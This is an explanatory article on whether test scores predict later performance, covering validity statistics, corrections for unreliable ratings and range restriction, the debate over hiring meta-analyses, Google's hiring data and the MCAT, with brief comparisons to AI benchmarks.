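# Do Test Scores Predict Performance? Job Interviews, the MCAT, the SAT and AI Benchmarks

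## What it means for a test to predict performance

Employers, universities and professional schools use test scores to make decisions about people before seeing how they perform. An admissions officer uses an exam result to guess how an applicant will do in four years of coursework, and a hiring manager uses an interview score to guess how a candidate will do the job. For about a century, psychologists have checked such guesses, mostly by testing people, waiting, and comparing their scores with their later performance. AI developers now publish similar scores for their models, and a company choosing a model for its accounts department has to make much the same guess as the hiring manager.

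Mass testing in the United States goes back to the First World War. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the Army gave about 1.75 million men either the Army Alpha, a multiple-choice intelligence test, or the Beta, a version for men who could not read English. This made intelligence testing famous, and schools and employers quickly adopted it. It also interested the College Board in using a psychological test for admissions instead of written essays, and the SAT followed in 1926. Employers were soon disappointed, because their tests in the 1920s failed fairly consistently to identify the workers who would do well. One study of managers found a negative relation between IQ scores and success.

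The SAT is still the best-known American college admission exam. According to the College Board's *How the SAT Is Structured*, it has 98 questions, most of them multiple choice, and takes 2 hours and 14 minutes. It has two sections, one for reading and writing and one for math. A student's results on the first half of each section determine how hard the second half is. Total scores run from 400 to 1600.

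Applicants to medical school take the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), a multiple-choice exam run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). According to the AAMC, three of the exam's four sections cover the natural, behavioral and social sciences that students need before studying medicine, and the fourth covers critical reading and reasoning. AAMC's *About the MCAT® Exam* notes that all US medical schools require the test for regular admission. Florida International University's *MCAT Information* reports that it has 230 questions and that total scores run from 472 to 528.

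"Employment test" is a looser term. It covers written tests of reasoning or job knowledge, work samples, in which the candidate does part of the actual job, and scored interviews, especially structured ones, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewers share a scoring guide.

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. Many benchmarks consist of exam or exam-style questions, and critics argue that people can learn little from these benchmarks about how a model will do at work.

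### The vocabulary of validity

The *criterion* is the outcome that a test's users want to predict. Absenteeism, turnover and job performance are among the most common criteria in workplace research, according to *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a paper from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. For the SAT, the criterion is usually college grades. For a coding model, it might be the share of its code changes that maintainers merge into a software project.

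Cronbach and Meehl (1955), two psychologists whose paper shaped how the field talks about validity, described the usual study design. The investigator picks a criterion, gives people the test, gets an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computes a correlation. That correlation is the *validity coefficient*, written r. To compute it, convert each person's test score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average, and do the same for the criterion. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.) Then multiply each person's two numbers and average the products:

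r = (1/n) · Σ (standardized test score × standardized criterion score)

People high on both or low on both raise the average, and people high on one and low on the other lower it. An r of 0 means no relation, and an r of 1 means perfect prediction. Negative values are possible, as with the managers of the 1920s, but rare for tests that stay in use.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a criterion measured later. Many studies are instead *concurrent*, meaning they test current employees and compare the scores with their latest ratings. These studies produce results within weeks, but only about people the company has already chosen and trained.

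A test can have high predictive validity without anyone knowing why. Other kinds of validity concern the reasons a test might work. *Content validity* is how well the questions cover the work or knowledge they should represent, and it is usually judged by experts. For example, according to AAMC's *What You Need to Know About the MCAT® Exam*, the MCAT covers skills and knowledge that medical educators, physicians, residents and medical students identified as key prerequisites. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability or trait it is meant to measure, such as "reasoning" or "conscientiousness", which nobody can observe directly. A test can fall short by leaving out part of that ability or trait, or by also measuring something else. For example, a warehouse safety test written in difficult English partly measures English skills.

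*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary to AI. It considers a model that solves International Math Olympiad problems accurately and compares two conclusions one might draw. The first is that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Textbook accuracy is a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, and Olympiad problems use some of the same techniques, so this conclusion needs relatively little further evidence. The second is that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Expert-level reasoning is a construct, and this conclusion needs much more evidence beyond the Olympiad score because human reasoning includes things like common sense that Olympiad problems hardly test.

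*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), also treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. So we can't say whether the SAT is valid without specifying what its scores are used for.

*Reliability*, a separate property, is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. The National Academies give the example of a student who takes a test twice and gets nearly the same score. Testers usually express reliability as a number from 0 to 1. One rule of thumb, from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, rates .90 and up as excellent and below .70 as possibly of limited use. A test can be reliable without predicting performance. For example, a bathroom scale gives very consistent readings,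 but they would not help a hospital choose surgeons.

*Incremental validity* is how much a test improves prediction beyond the information a decision maker already has, and it is often the number they need. Suppose high-school grades correlate 0.50 with college grades, a test correlates 0.40 with college grades, and the test and high-school grades correlate 0.50 with each other (invented but plausible figures). The best weighted combination of the two then correlates 0.53 with college grades. The test adds only 0.03 to the correlation because most of what it predicts is already predicted by high-school grades. If the admissions office had no high-school grades, the same test would raise the correlation from zero to 0.40.

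### What a coefficient means in practice

Validity coefficients for real tests mostly fall well below 0.6, and it's hard to tell whether a figure like 0.3 is good. In *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Allred thought the coefficient was hard to understand without technical training and proposed showing success rates instead. She made up data for 1,000 people with test and performance scores from 0 to 50, and counted a performance score above 25 as success. With a validity of 0.52, 79% of the people in the highest band of test scores succeeded, against 14% in the lowest band. With a validity of 0.19, the figures were 67% and 41%. People who scored higher on the weaker test were still more likely to succeed, but an employer who relied on it would turn away a lot of good workers.

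A simple formula gives a similar reading for any coefficient. If test scores and job performance both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and do so jointly, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

*Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) proposed this way of expressing a correlation. The same number is also the probability that, of two people who take the test, the one with the higher score does better on the job. In an example from *CL*, a statistics handout from East Carolina University, the heights of fathers and sons correlate about 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

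The arcsine comes from geometry. Job performance can be written as r times the test score plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the test. Each person is then a point on a graph, with the test score on one axis and the remainder, in standard deviations, on the other. If both follow normal curves, the cloud of points is round, so the share of people in any wedge from the center depends only on the wedge's angle. The people in the top half on the test fill a half-circle, and so do the people in the top half on the job. At r = 0 the two half-circles overlap by 90 degrees out of 180, so someone in the top half on the test has a 50% chance of being in the top half on the job. As r grows, the second half-circle rotates toward the first. At r = 0.50 it has rotated 30 degrees, which is the arcsine of 0.50, so the overlap is 120 degrees and the chance is 67%.

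| Validity coefficient (r) | Chance that a top-half scorer is a top-half performer | Share of variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.19 | 56% | 4% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 9% |
| 0.42 | 64% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At r = 0.30, if an employer hires only from the top half of scorers, about 40 of every 100 hires will land in the bottom half of performers. With a lottery, about 50 would, a difference of about a hundred people across a thousand hires.

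The last column shows r squared, which critics of testing often quote. It is the share of the variance in performance that test scores explain, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The figure is correct, but it understates a test's value to an employer, because the gain from hiring high scorers is proportional to r. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, perform r standard deviations above average on the job. If an employer hires only the top tenth of scorers, their test scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect test, their job performance would also average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.30, it would average about 0.53, which is 30% of the possible gain, even though the test explains only 9% of the variance.

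Schmidt and Hunter point out in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998), probably the most cited summary of hiring research, that the economic value of a selection method rises in direct proportion to r. In *A Note on Presenting What Predictive Validity Numbers Mean* (2009), a study of the GRE, the American graduate school entrance exam, Cline, Burton and Bridgeman warn that readers are likely to misinterpret both r and the percentage of variance, and that a predictor with a small percentage can matter a good deal in practice. The percentage of variance, which is r squared, is useful for some purposes, such as separating the contributions of several unrelated predictors, but it's a poor guide to whether a test is worth giving.

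Two tests with the same validity can also be wrong at different score levels. Two of Allred's invented data sets had a validity of 0.65. In one, everyone with a high test score performed well, while low scorers turned up at every level of performance. In the other, low scorers were fairly predictable, while high scorers' performance varied widely. A hospital that can't risk a single bad hire should choose the first test over the second, but it couldn't tell them apart from the coefficient alone.

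### Two corrections

The correlation in a study's data is usually lower than the one researchers want to estimate. The reasons were clear early on, and psychologists still use a correction that Karl Pearson published in 1903 and another that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

Spearman's deals with an unreliable criterion. Suppose two supervisors rate the same workers and their ratings correlate only 0.60. Some of each rating then reflects the worker and some reflects the supervisor's mood, memory or luck in what they happened to see. No test can predict the luck. Random error of this kind shrinks every correlation with the ratings by the square root of their reliability, so dividing by that square root undoes the shrinkage:

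corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion)

If a test has an observed correlation of 0.25 with supervisor ratings, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.25 / √0.60, or about 0.32. The correction is for errors in the ratings, because an employer cares about a worker's real performance, not one supervisor's imperfect rating of it. Researchers don't normally correct for errors in the test as well, because the employer has to make decisions using the actual scores.

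Pearson's correction deals with range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study covers only people with similar scores. A company can rate only the applicants it hired. If it hired high scorers, the study has no low scorers left to compare them with, and the test looks less useful than it was at the moment of choosing. The correction needs U, the spread (standard deviation) of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those selected:

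corrected r = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With an observed r of 0.25 and U = 1.5, the formula gives 0.375/√1.078, or 0.36. The formula assumes that a given difference in test score goes with the same difference in performance among applicants as among employees, and that performance varies equally around that trend in both groups. Multiplying the spread of scores by U then multiplies the spread of the predictable part of performance by U and leaves the unpredictable part unchanged. The denominator combines the two parts into the total spread of performance.

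U is larger when the employer is more selective. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates that if a company hires exactly the top half of scorers, the spread of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the spread among all applicants, so U is 1.67. The formula would then raise a correlation of 0.25 to 0.40.

Analysts who make both corrections start with the one for reliability, which raises the 0.25 to 0.32. Correcting for range restriction with U = 1.5 then raises it to 0.46. Together, the corrections increase the top-half chance from 58% to 65% with no new data. Each step is sound if its inputs are right. But few studies report the spread of applicants' scores, so researchers often borrow a value of U from other studies, and they have disagreed sharply about whether the borrowed values were too high. Readers therefore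 need to know whether a validity coefficient is observed or corrected before they interpret it.

### The criterion problem

No formula can fix a criterion that measures the wrong thing. Psychologists learned this with some difficulty during the Second World War, in an episode the National Research Council describes at length.

Between 1926 and 1935, 61% of American air cadets failed flight training. The Army and Navy later needed thousands of pilots, so they brought in psychologists to build better selection tests and judged the tests by whether candidates finished training. The Army also sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores, so the results needed no correction for range restriction. More than 70% of the group failed, and few selection tests have predicted failure better. Every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9% in the highest.

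Captain John Jenkins, who led the Navy's psychologists, wanted to know whether the tests also picked out good combat pilots. His team asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly wing with and two they would not want flying wing on them. The final report compared those nominations with the test scores and concluded that none of the tests built to predict training success predicted combat performance to any marked degree.

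There are reasons for caution about that result. The men who reached the Pacific had already passed selection and training, so range restriction would have weakened any correlation, and nominations by fellow pilots are a rough measure. However, the Army's own combat study used quite different criteria, including photographs of bombing strikes, and the report drew the same conclusion from it. Most likely, finishing flight school and fighting well draw on partly different abilities, and the tests measured mainly those that flight school required.

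Peacetime research mostly relies on criteria that are easy to get. Supervisor ratings are the most common, because they are cheap and because it seems reasonable that a boss would know who is doing well. But raters are known to give an employee similar marks on supposedly separate qualities (the halo effect), mark too generously, bunch everybody together, and contradict themselves from one occasion to the next. Psychologists spent decades redesigning the forms, for instance by attaching a description of concrete behavior to each point on the scale, but the National Research Council concluded that accuracy barely improved. The reliability correction helps only with the inconsistency. If supervisors reliably reward people who are pleasant to talk to, the corrected figure is a better estimate of how well the test predicts being pleasant to talk to, which an interview might predict very well.

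A poor criterion can make a test look better than it is, as well as hide its value. Grades and licensing exams both depend heavily on exam-taking, so when an admission test predicts them, some of the agreement may come from a skill at exams that matters little in a clinic or an office. The National Research Council notes that if medical school entrance exams measure scientific knowledge and not diagnostic skill, medical research may prosper while everyday treatment suffers. If a study used medical school science grades as its criterion, the exam would still appear to work.

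Most applied psychologists think the most convincing criterion is how well people do real tasks from the job under standard conditions. Measuring this is expensive, and few employers have paid for it. The US military did so on a large scale in the 1980s, when the four services developed about 16 kinds of proficiency measure, including hands-on tests, for enlisted personnel in their first term. Anyone validating an AI benchmark faces a similar choice between scores on another benchmark, which cost almost nothing to collect, and judgments of the model's work by people who know the job and have time to check it.

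## Hiring: meta-analyses of interviews, ability tests and work samples

In a predictive study of a hiring test, a company tests applicants, hires some of them, and collects supervisors' ratings months or years later. Ideally nobody looks at the scores until then, so that the company hires some low scorers too. Few companies will wait that long, and most run a concurrent study on the staff they already have. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 80% of studies in the hiring literature are concurrent (*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, 2023).

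Over several decades, the US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). Most tested current employees. In the others, its offices tested job applicants but didn't give employers the scores, so the scores could not affect who was hired. The best-known number in hiring research comes from this program.

A single study typically covers only 40 to 70 employees, which is usually too few for a reliable estimate. If a test's true correlation with ratings is 0.30 and a hundred companies each test 50 employees, about a third of them will get a result below 0.17 or above 0.43 by chance. From the 1930s to the 1970s, psychologists took such differences to mean that a test's validity depended on subtle features of each workplace. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter showed in 1977 that most of the differences came from chance and measurement problems, and they helped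 develop meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one estimate.

In hiring research, analysts typically collect every validity study they can find for one kind of test and average the correlations, giving large studies more weight. They then correct the average for unreliable ratings, often taking the reliability to be 0.52 or 0.60, based on research on how well two supervisors agree. This raises the average by 39% or 29%. Next they correct for range restriction. Few studies report U, the ratio of the applicants' spread of scores to that of the people hired, so the analysts average U over the studies that do and apply that average to the rest. Finally, they estimate how much the results would vary through chance and measurement problems, and subtract that from the variation they observed. The remainder, expressed as a standard deviation, estimates how much the test's validity really differs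 between workplaces.

### The 1998 estimates

In their 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter applied this approach to 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. Work samples had a validity of 0.54, tests of general mental ability 0.51, structured interviews 0.51 and job knowledge tests 0.48. Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems useful at the time, had a validity of 0.38, years of education 0.10 and handwriting analysis 0.02.

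Three of those methods had nearly the same validity, but Schmidt and Hunter built their advice around ability tests. These tests are cheap, work for applicants with no experience, and are the best available predictor of how quickly people learn a job. They also had far more evidence behind them, with thousands of studies compared with 89 for structured interviews. So Schmidt and Hunter calculated how much each other method would add to an ability test. Adding a structured interview raised the validity from 0.51 to 0.63, while adding an unstructured one raised it only to 0.55.

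The 0.51 for ability tests applied to jobs of medium complexity, which made up 62% of American jobs. It came from Hunter's earlier analysis of the GATB studies, in which validity fell with job complexity, from 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs to 0.23 for completely unskilled work.

### Why the estimates fell

In a critique published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, Sackett and colleagues accepted the range-restriction formula but objected to the values of U that analysts had been putting into it. They acknowledged that they had followed the same practice in their own research and taught it to their students.

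Analysts need applicants' scores to calculate U, and few studies other than predictive ones have them. In some predictive studies, the employer hired on the test being studied, which greatly reduces the spread of scores. Analysts then applied the resulting U to concurrent studies too, where employers had hired on something else.

Suppose a company hired its staff by interview and later gives them a reasoning test. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of reasoning scores only as far as interview scores and reasoning scores go together. If r is their correlation among applicants, and u is the spread of interview scores among those hired as a share of the spread among all applicants, then the spread of reasoning scores shrinks to

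√(1 − r²(1 − u²))

of what it was. Only r² of the variance in reasoning scores is tied to the interview, so only that part can shrink. If the company hired the top half of interviewees, u is 0.60. With r at 0.50, the spread of reasoning scores falls to 0.92 and U is 1.09. If the company had hired the top half on the reasoning test itself, U would be 1.67.

The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between two kinds of hiring method was about 0.50, and they concluded that the right correction for range restriction in most concurrent studies is between zero and 10%. By contrast, Salgado and colleagues' 2003 analysis of ability tests in Europe had estimates of U for 20 of its 120 studies and applied their average, 1.61, to all of them. Together with the reliability correction, this raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

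Some of the values of U were doubtful even for predictive studies. About half of those in the European analysis were guessed from hiring rates, assuming that the company had hired on test scores alone. Sackett and colleagues checked that assumption against SAT data from 174 colleges. The colleges admitted 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2. For the concurrent studies in their 2014 analysis of interviews, Huffcutt and colleagues had no information about earlier hiring and assumed that the companies had hired 5% of applicants.

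Hunter used a U of 1.5 to get the famous 0.51. He had no applicant scores, so he pooled employees from all the jobs in the GATB studies and used their spread in place of the applicants'. But a pool of everyone from laborers to engineers is probably more varied than the applicants for any one job. Since no employer in these studies had hired on the GATB, a U of 1.5 would require nearly all of them to have hired a small fraction of applicants using something that correlated about 0.90 with the GATB. A later set of 264 GATB studies, run the same way, gave a U of 1.06.

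Where they had no trustworthy U, Sackett and colleagues corrected only for unreliable ratings, because they preferred a small underestimate to a potentially large overestimate. They also used newer meta-analyses where these existed.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Average before corrections | Revised estimate | Standard deviation between workplaces | Middle 80% of workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
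| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

The corrections don't explain every drop in the table. The old figure for work samples came from a review that predates meta-analysis, and Schmidt and Hunter had not corrected it for range restriction. The new one comes from 54 studies, 53 of them concurrent. For unstructured interviews, the old figure of 0.38 came from nine studies with 531 people. Removing the range-restriction correction lowers it to 0.27, and the rest of the drop comes from using a newer set of 23 studies with 2,594 people. For ability tests, removing the correction accounts for most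 of the drop.

These changes matter to employers. Schmidt and Hunter report that among skilled workers, the standard deviation of output is 32% of the average. An employer who hires the top half of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.51 can expect them to produce about 13% more than people hired at random. With a validity of 0.31, the gain is about 8%.

Structured interviews now have the highest average validity, but also one of the widest spreads. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading their validity as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". At one workplace in ten, a structured interview has a validity below 0.18, which is about the average for unstructured interviews. At roughly one workplace in ten, unstructured interviews don't predict performance at all. An employer who cares more about avoiding a useless method than about the average might do better with scored questionnaires on applicants'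 past experience (biodata). When the scoring is based on data from past employees, these questionnaires have an average validity of 0.38, and at nine workplaces in ten it should be above 0.26.

### The dispute

Many practitioners told Sackett and colleagues they were relieved, because they had never been able to reproduce the old values in their own companies. Others thought the revision had gone too far. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the case for not correcting concurrent studies for range restriction and described hiring situations in which the restriction would be heavy.

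Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, added that range restriction depends on the kind of test. They put the average spread of scores among employees at about 0.70 of the applicants' spread for ability tests and about 0.90 for personality tests, so a blanket rule of no correction ignores this difference. Employers may have been selective even when nobody recorded how they chose. Oh and colleagues would estimate the applicants' spread by reducing the spread in national norms by 10%, an adjustment Sackett and a coauthor worked out in 1994.

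They also argued that concurrent and predictive studies find similar validities, which suggests similar range restriction in both, and quoted a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues in support. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, pointed out that the quotation stops halfway through the sentence. In the 1984 review, ability tests had an average validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 in predictive studies where the employer hired on them. We would expect this pattern if range restriction occurs mainly when employers hire on the scores. If the concurrent studies had no restriction, the gap between 0.34 and 0.26 corresponds to a U of about 1.3, well below the 1.5 to 1.67 in the meta-analyses of ability tests.

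The reply makes one concession on the GATB. Other researchers had re-examined hundreds of the original technical reports and found less restriction than Hunter had, and after the 10% adjustment their data imply a U of about 1.16. Under the ordinary formula, that would raise Sackett's estimate for the older GATB studies from 0.32 to about 0.37. So the concurrent studies probably did have some restriction, as the critics say, but not nearly enough to raise the estimate back to 0.51.

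In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues favor correction whenever the necessary information exists. When a company doesn't use a test to hire, the range of its hires' test scores is heavily restricted only if it hires very few applicants or hires on something that correlates about 0.70 or more with the test. They doubt that most studies in the literature come from such companies. Their 2022 paper had already tested a severe case, in which every company hired 5% of its applicants on a measure correlating 0.50 with the test. Combined with the lower figure for the reliability of ratings, this raised the validity estimates to 0.36 for ability tests and 0.48 for structured interviews.

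Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objected that the new comparison ignored job complexity. He called it "comparing apples and oranges" because the old 0.51 was for medium-complexity jobs and corrected for range restriction, while the new 0.31 is for all jobs and has no such correction. Sackett and colleagues had argued in their 2022 paper that an ability figure for all jobs makes a fairer comparison, because the estimates for interviews and other methods also mix jobs of every complexity.

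Before corrections, the average validity was 0.28 in the medium-complexity GATB studies that Hunter used and 0.25 across all the jobs. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises these to 0.36 and 0.32. Mixing the jobs therefore accounts for about 0.04 of the fall from 0.51. Most of the rest comes from Hunter's range-restriction correction, which had raised 0.36 to 0.51.

Kulikowski is still right that an average over all jobs is a poor guide to any particular job. If Hunter used the same U at every level, removing that correction leaves validities of roughly 0.43 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.16 for unskilled ones. The same reasoning test should therefore predict performance better at a law firm than in a warehouse.

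He also argued that people sort themselves into jobs that suit their abilities, so any group of employees is a narrow selection. But much of this sorting happens before anyone applies, so it narrows the applicant pool too. An employer needs to know how well a test works among applicants, not among the whole population. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, trace overcorrection to the use of national norms instead of the spread of scores in recent local applicant pools.

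A different objection concerns the criterion. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, went back to a set of studies, separate from the GATB, that Hunter had analyzed in 1983. Ability tests had a validity of 0.27 when the criterion was supervisor ratings and 0.49 when it was hands-on tests of job tasks. Both figures are corrected for unreliability in the criterion but not for range restriction, so the argument about U doesn't affect them.

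Sackett and colleagues reply that a soldier repairing a radio in front of an examiner is making a maximum effort, while ratings reflect what people do on ordinary days, when motivation matters more. Cucina and Hayes doubt this, because in Army research personality measures predicted the hands-on tests about as well as they usually predict other criteria. Both criteria have faults, since ratings can reward likability and hands-on tests are still tests rather than everyday work. Ability tests are probably considerably better at predicting whether people *can* do the work than at predicting how their bosses will rate them.

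Newer studies give a lower estimate. The GATB studies behind the 0.51 are all at least 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024), a meta-analysis that Sackett co-wrote, covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average validity was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between workplaces.

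When the team presented early results in 2022, some listeners suspected that the sample was skewed toward studies by people promoting new tests, who would want ability tests to look weak. The team compared studies with and without that aim and found no difference. Cucina and Hayes find the drop in validity paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and ability tests used to predict performance better in more complex jobs. Sackett and colleagues think that jobs now also involve more teamwork, so ability predicts a smaller part of what supervisors rate. That's plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

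The difference between the old and new validity estimates matters less for an employer who uses several methods together. Sackett and colleagues calculated the average validity of every combination of one to five common methods and got 0.51 with the old estimates and 0.47 with the new ones. But ability tests add much less under the new estimates. Dropping the ability test from a set of six methods cut the validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old estimates, and only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. This matters to employers because ability tests also show large average differences between racial groups. Murphy, in *Interpreting validity evidence* (2023), thinks psychologists should stop ranking single methods, since companies rarely hire on one score and don't agree on what good performance is.

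### What Google could learn from its own staff

In 2013 Laszlo Bock, then head of human resources at Google, told *The New York Times* that the company had compared its hiring data with how employees later performed. He said brainteasers, such as how many golf balls would fit in an airplane, predicted nothing. College grades and test scores predicted performance only for new graduates, and only slightly.

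Bock was describing the people Google had hired, who were a small fraction of those who applied. Suppose a company hires the top 1% of applicants on a test that correlates 0.40 with performance among all applicants. The spread of scores among the people hired is then 0.31 of the spread among applicants. Running the range-restriction formula in reverse gives the correlation that the company would see among its staff:

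0.31 × 0.40 / √(1 + 0.40² × (0.31² − 1)) = 0.13

A study of 50 employees is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.13 from zero, but Google has many thousands of employees, enough to detect a correlation of that size. Hiring on test scores alone can only shrink a correlation, not remove it, so it can't explain the result if the true correlation among Google's staff was zero.

Google didn't hire on test scores alone, though. Suppose a company adds each applicant's test score to their interview score and hires the 1% with the highest totals. Among applicants, the two scores are uncorrelated, and each correlates 0.40 with performance. Applicants with middling test scores are hired only if they interview very well, so the employees with the lowest test scores tend to have the best interviews. Their strong interviews offset their lower test scores, and the correlation between test scores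 and performance among employees falls to 0.06. If the company gives the test twice the weight of the interview, the correlation falls to about −0.07.

The usual correction would raise the 0.06 only to 0.08, because it assumes that the company selected on the test alone. An analyst who had only employee records might well advise the company to drop the test. If the company then hired the top 1% on the interview alone, its average new hire would fall from 1.5 to 1.1 standard deviations above the average applicant.

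Bock may still have been right. A worthless test would also show no correlation among employees, so Google's records fit both explanations. Google could have told them apart only by hiring some applicants regardless of their scores, as the Army did with its 1,311 trainee pilots. Google's data show only that a manager choosing between two current employees would learn almost nothing from their old grades.

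According to Goldmintz, a management blogger, Bock's book *Work Rules!* cites Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 paper as the scientific backing for Google's use of work samples and structured interviews.

### What the better methods have in common

If an interviewer asks one candidate about a failed project and another about their career plans, the difference between their scores partly reflects the questions. Asking everyone the same questions removes that source of error, and a scoring guide reduces the differences between strict and generous interviewers. The gap between 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones suggests that these steps help a great deal. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the two averages come largely from different studies, and companies that structure their interviews may also be more careful about the rest of their hiring.

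Biodata questionnaires provide cleaner evidence that scoring matters. Researchers can score them by expert judgment about which answers are good, or by checking which answers went with good performance in the past. The average validity is 0.22 for expert scoring and 0.40 for scoring from past data. Validity was still higher for scoring from past data in 18 studies where researchers scored the same questions both ways.

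Tests also predict performance better when their content is close to the job. Tests of knowledge specific to a job had an average validity of 0.31 before corrections, compared with 0.22 for a larger set of studies that included tests with little connection to the work, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. Personality questionnaires also predict performance better when they ask how people behave at work instead of in general. The validity of emotional stability rises from 0.09 to 0.23, and that of conscientiousness from 0.19 to 0.25. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for an old idea in hiring research, that sampling the behavior a job requires is better than measuring a general trait that should lead to it.

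Work samples and job knowledge tests only suit applicants who already know the work, and interviewing thousands of people in person is rarely practical. Sackett and colleagues also can't tell from existing research whether structured interviews work as well for beginners, who have no relevant experience to discuss.

Employers also can't buy a standard structured interview. Kulikowski imagines a manager who reads that structured interviews predict performance and wonders whether it's enough to ask random questions in a fixed order. He thinks it probably isn't, and that she would have to spend time and money developing good questions, while an ability test is ready to use. Sackett and colleagues suspect that uneven quality is one reason why structured interviews predict performance much better in some workplaces than in others.

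## The MCAT: following medical students into practice

Medical schools keep better records than most employers. They know the test scores of everyone who applied, and their graduates later take national exams and work under supervisors who rate them. Researchers can therefore compare MCAT scores with a series of later measures, starting with classroom exams and moving closer to patient care.

According to AAMC's *Using MCAT Data in 2026 Medical Student Selection* (2025), the MCAT's three science sections cover the biology and biochemistry of living systems, the chemistry and physics behind them, and the psychological, social and biological basis of behavior. They test ten broad concepts, such as how organ systems keep the body stable, and four skills, including reasoning about research design and reading data from graphs. The fourth section asks questions about passages from the humanities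 and social sciences, and the passages and questions contain everything needed to answer. Each section is scored from 118 to 132, and the total score is the sum of the four.

The AAMC redesigned the exam in 2015, adding biochemistry, psychology, sociology and scientific reasoning. The previous version tested biological sciences, physical sciences and verbal reasoning. Most evidence about doctors' later careers comes from the older versions, because the first students admitted with the new scores only began to graduate around 2020.

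Admissions committees rely heavily on MCAT scores. Among people who applied between 2022 and 2024, 80% of those with 518 or more got into at least one school, compared with 23% of those with 498 to 501 and 1% of those below 486. Studies of enrolled students therefore have range restriction, but we can estimate U from the AAMC's table instead of taking it from other studies. Treating everyone in a score band as being at its middle gives a standard deviation of about 10.6 points for all applicants and 7.4 for those accepted, so U is about 1.43 nationally.

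### Grades before the wards

The largest study of the current exam followed students who entered 17 US and Canadian medical schools in 2016 and 2017. AAMC's *MCAT Validity Data Report* (2024) gives the results. It also gives figures from nearly all US schools for Step 2 CK, a national licensing exam. The researchers calculated correlations separately at each school, corrected them for range restriction using that school's applicants, and reported the median across schools. They didn't correct for unreliable grades.

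| Outcome | Schools | Students | MCAT alone | College grades alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical courses | 17 | 2,756 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Exams during clinical rotations | 16 | 2,324 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Grades in clinical rotations | 14 | 2,097 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Step 2 CK licensing exam | 146 | 20,794 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

MCAT scores had a correlation of 0.59 with average performance in preclinical courses, which students take before they start working on hospital wards. That correlation is high by the standards of hiring research. But most of these courses teach natural sciences, and schools grade them largely with exams, so the performance being predicted is very similar to the test. The AAMC also owns the exam it was evaluating.

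*The predictive validity of the MCAT for medical school performance* (Donnon, Paolucci and Violato, 2007), a meta-analysis of published studies of earlier versions of the test, found a correlation of 0.39 between MCAT scores and preclinical performance. The AAMC's correlation is higher probably in part because it corrects for range restriction, and the redesign of the test may also contribute.

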